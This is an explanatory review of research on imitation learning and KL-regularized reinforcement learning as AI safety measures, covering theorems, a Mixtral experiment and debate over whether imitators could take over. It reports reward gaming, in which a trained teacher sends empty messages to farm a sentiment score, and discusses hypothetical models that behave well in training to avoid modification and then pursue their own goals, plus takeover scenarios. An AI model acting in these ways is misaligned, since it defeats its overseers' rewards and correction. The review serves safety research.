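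Consider an event that has never happened before. For every program in the mixture, there is a longer one that behaves identically until the event happens and then pursues the reward. Let Δ be the number of extra bits needed to describe the event, the reward and the level of reward to aim for, plus a small constant for the search. The two programs have made the same predictions so far, so the data can't have changed their relative weights, and the longer one still has at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the original.

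After the event, at least a share 2^(−Δ) of the imitator's prediction therefore comes from reward-seeking programs. A new policy can switch to seeking reward with a total divergence of about Δ bits, or 0.69Δ nats. If Δ were 20 bits, that would be about 14 nats over all the policy's remaining actions. This total doesn't depend on how safely people have acted, or directly on how much data the imitator has received.

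More data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened. The theorem's companion result shows that this progress is very slow, since the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

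No computer can run the imitator in the theorem. The theorem shows only that a reward-seeking policy with a small KL divergence from this imitator exists, and a learning algorithm would still have to find it. Whether seeking the reward is harmful depends on the reward.

The researchers tested part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, a language model from 2023. The model generated both sides of a conversation between a teacher and a student, and they trained the teacher with reinforcement learning. The reward was a separate sentiment classifier's score, from 0 to 1, for how positive the student's replies were. Each conversation had 256 tokens, and they designed the teacher's policy so that its total divergence from the original model couldn't exceed a budget of 10 or 20 nats.

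The teacher learned to send empty messages. The student often replied with empty messages too, which the classifier rated as neutral, for a reward of 0.5. The teacher used much of its KL budget on the first few empty messages, after which another empty message was the natural continuation and added very little divergence. With a budget of 20 nats, it also learned to use single line breaks instead of double ones, which left room for more replies.

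Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compared the trained teachers' conversations with the original model's. It chose the original's in 85% of comparisons with the 10-nat teacher and 89% with the 20-nat teacher.

A policy within 10 nats of the imitator it was trained from can turn something that happens once in e¹⁰, or about 22,000, conversations into something that happens every time. The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep answering a student with silence. If they are right, the trained teacher is further from people than from the imitator. However, they were judging what the training data contains and didn't measure it.

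In longer conversations with the same total budget, the 10-nat teacher was silent about as often as in shorter ones, and the 20-nat teacher was silent more often. The divergence per token had fallen, but the behaviour was no closer to the original. This is good evidence for limiting divergence over whole conversations instead of per token.

The experiment doesn't test the theorem's claim that policies with nearly the highest possible reward are simple. Silence is simple for reasons unrelated to this reward. The researchers also discarded one of the four runs with the smaller budget because that teacher had learned to earn much less reward.

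A trusted reference policy doesn't remove every difficulty either. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tested penalties for moving away from a known safe policy, using KL and one other divergence. Over ten random seeds, any penalty strong enough to prevent reward hacking, in which a policy earns reward in unintended ways, often also prevented the improvement the researchers wanted.

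### An imitator that asks for help

An imitator can avoid the triangle problem by never giving an action more probability than the human does. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) describes an imitator that achieves this with high probability. It keeps a list of the most plausible models of the human and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the human to act.

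For example, suppose the list has two models, one that gives A 70% and B 30%, and another that gives A 60% and B 40%. The imitator then chooses A 60% of the time, chooses B 30% of the time, and asks for help the remaining 10%.

A number α sets how long the list is. The imitator ranks the models by their current weight, and a model is on the list if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models above it. If the true model starts with weight w, it stays on the list forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. As long as the true model is on the list, the imitator never chooses an action on its own that the demonstrator would never take.

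The need for help also declines. If θₜ is the probability of asking at step t, and there are A possible actions, then

expected sum of θₜ³ over all time ≤ A × (24/w + 12) / α³

The sum of the cubed probabilities of asking can stay finite only if the probability of asking approaches zero. But the bound is very loose. With two actions, w = 1% and α = 0.1%, the true model stays on the list with a probability of at least 90%, and the bound is about 4.8 × 10¹², which would allow the imitator to ask 10% of the time for 4.8 × 10¹⁵ steps.

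The imitator did far better in a toy example with about half a million possible models, where it chose restaurants for demanding clients of a travel agency. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help an average of 487 times per run, or on about 1.5% of steps. No client left because of unsuitable choices.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda also prove that any event that is very unlikely when the demonstrator acts remains unlikely when the imitator acts. Their upper bound on the event's probability under the imitator loosens as the number of steps grows, and tightens only slowly as the event becomes rarer under the demonstrator. If the event is impossible when the demonstrator acts, the bound is zero.

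Cohen, Bengio and colleagues propose using this imitator as the reference for reinforcement learning. Since it never gives an action more probability than the human does,

KL(new ‖ cautious imitator) ≥ KL(new ‖ human)

A policy within 10 nats of the cautious imitator is then also within 10 nats of the human. Like the imitator, that policy must sometimes ask for help, because every action has an infinite penalty when the plausible models disagree completely.

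Nobody knows how to build a good approximation of this imitator for language. The proofs assume that the list of candidates includes the exact human policy, which is unlikely for any real model. Choosing α also requires an estimate of w. An ensemble of models could replace the list, but Cohen, Bengio and colleagues are reluctant to rely on one where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that it covers all the plausible explanations.

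### Would a very good imitator be safe?

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue that an advanced imitator of humans would very probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would let everyone die if they did. An imitator that took control and allowed extinction would therefore be imitating humans very badly, which an advanced imitator should not do. They conclude that anyone who predicts such an outcome needs a careful argument for it.

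Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, argues that a flexible model that imitates human decisions well should learn something like a planning process, because those decisions partly come from planning. It probably won't learn exactly the right one. For example, people might plan only a limited number of steps ahead, while the model learns to plan without a limit. Such a planner could seek resources or control as a means to its goals. Krueger is very uncertain how much this concern matters, and notes that small errors in imitation may be harmless and that developers could choose models that don't plan.

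Cohen and Hutter consider a version of this argument in which "achieve X optimally" is a simpler description of the data than "achieve X as a human would". They reply that the two are easy to tell apart, because even the most determined people don't try to take over the world to make sure they finish a task. A model that assumed optimal planning would predict human actions badly, and training would correct it. A model that planned optimally only in a few special contexts would be more complicated than one that acted like a human everywhere.

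This is a strong reply if the training data contain many situations where the two kinds of planner would act differently. Most human decisions offer no chance to gain enormous power, so a planner with a limited horizon and one without might usually choose the same action. If they differed in only one context in a million, their losses would barely differ, and the outcome would depend on which planner the training method favours.

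Evan Hubinger and colleagues raised a related possibility in 2019. A model might contain a goal-directed part that behaves well during training so that training won't change it, and then pursues its own goals after deployment. Cohen and Hutter point out that the original paper discussed reinforcement learning and claimed only that this might happen. They give two reasons to doubt it for imitators:

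- The goal-directed part would need to believe that its outputs affect its future parameters and the outside world. It has no need for such beliefs, because predicting the next action well only requires it to understand the current computation.
- During training, all this part does is approve the output of another part that imitates people. A constant could do the same job, so training should gradually replace it.

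They acknowledge that the second reason isn't conclusive and may depend on the model's architecture. The two sides disagree about which of these models training would find. The loss can't resolve this disagreement, because it doesn't depend on what a model does in contexts that arise only after deployment.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, made two other arguments. He argued first that good prediction requires decisions about what to think about, so part of the predictor will pursue accuracy as a goal and may seek control of the world to achieve it. Cohen and Hutter answer that the simplest model of those decisions' effects includes only the computation itself, because the decisions have never visibly affected anything outside it. He also argued that a model able to simulate human reasoning about means and ends has that ability itself. They reply that human planning is far from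 optimal, and that a plan computed inside a predictor has no effect unless something carries it out. The distinction between computing a plan and carrying it out is less clear once the model's predicted actions become real ones, but a faithful imitator would then carry out human plans.

The remaining two arguments are more speculative, and Paul Christiano and Gwern Branwen, who proposed them, didn't present them as likely. Christiano suggested that a powerful predictor might give significant weight to the hypothesis that its data come from intelligent beings who are simulating our world in order to influence it. Cohen and Hutter reply that a simpler hypothesis, without the beings, would explain the same data. Branwen imagined a model that comes to treat its own text as a story about an AI that takes over the world, and continues the story. Cohen and Hutter reply that a human author can describe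 a takeover but can't write a plan that would work, so a good imitator of that author wouldn't write one either.

The mathematics supports only part of the case for safety. It proves that an imitator with a small total divergence will rarely do anything that people never do, but the total has to cover the imitator's entire use. To limit the probability of a forbidden event to 0.1% over a trillion tokens, the average divergence would have to be about 10⁻¹⁵ nats per token, and no result shows that a real model will get that close. Cohen and Hutter therefore also have to rely on the informal but quite plausible idea that a good imitator's errors won't add up to a competent plan for taking over the world.

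The bound also assumes that the imitator faces the situations that people faced. An advanced imitator that runs in millions of copies, or much faster than a person, would soon meet situations no human has been in. The bound also does not rule out harm that people do cause, so a perfect imitator of a population that includes fraudsters would commit fraud at the same rate as that population.

Krueger's first premise, that imitating planners produces a planner, doesn't follow from a small divergence either. The divergence depends only on the probabilities of actions, so models that compute those probabilities in different ways can have the same divergence. The results on rare contexts show only that a dangerous planner could have a very low loss, not that training would produce one.

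Cohen and Hutter limit their conclusion to imitators. They consider reinforcement learning agents that plan over the long term a serious extinction risk, because training makes those agents as competent as possible rather than as human-like as possible. Their argument therefore doesn't cover an imitator that developers have trained further with reinforcement learning, even if it stays within a few nats of the original imitator.
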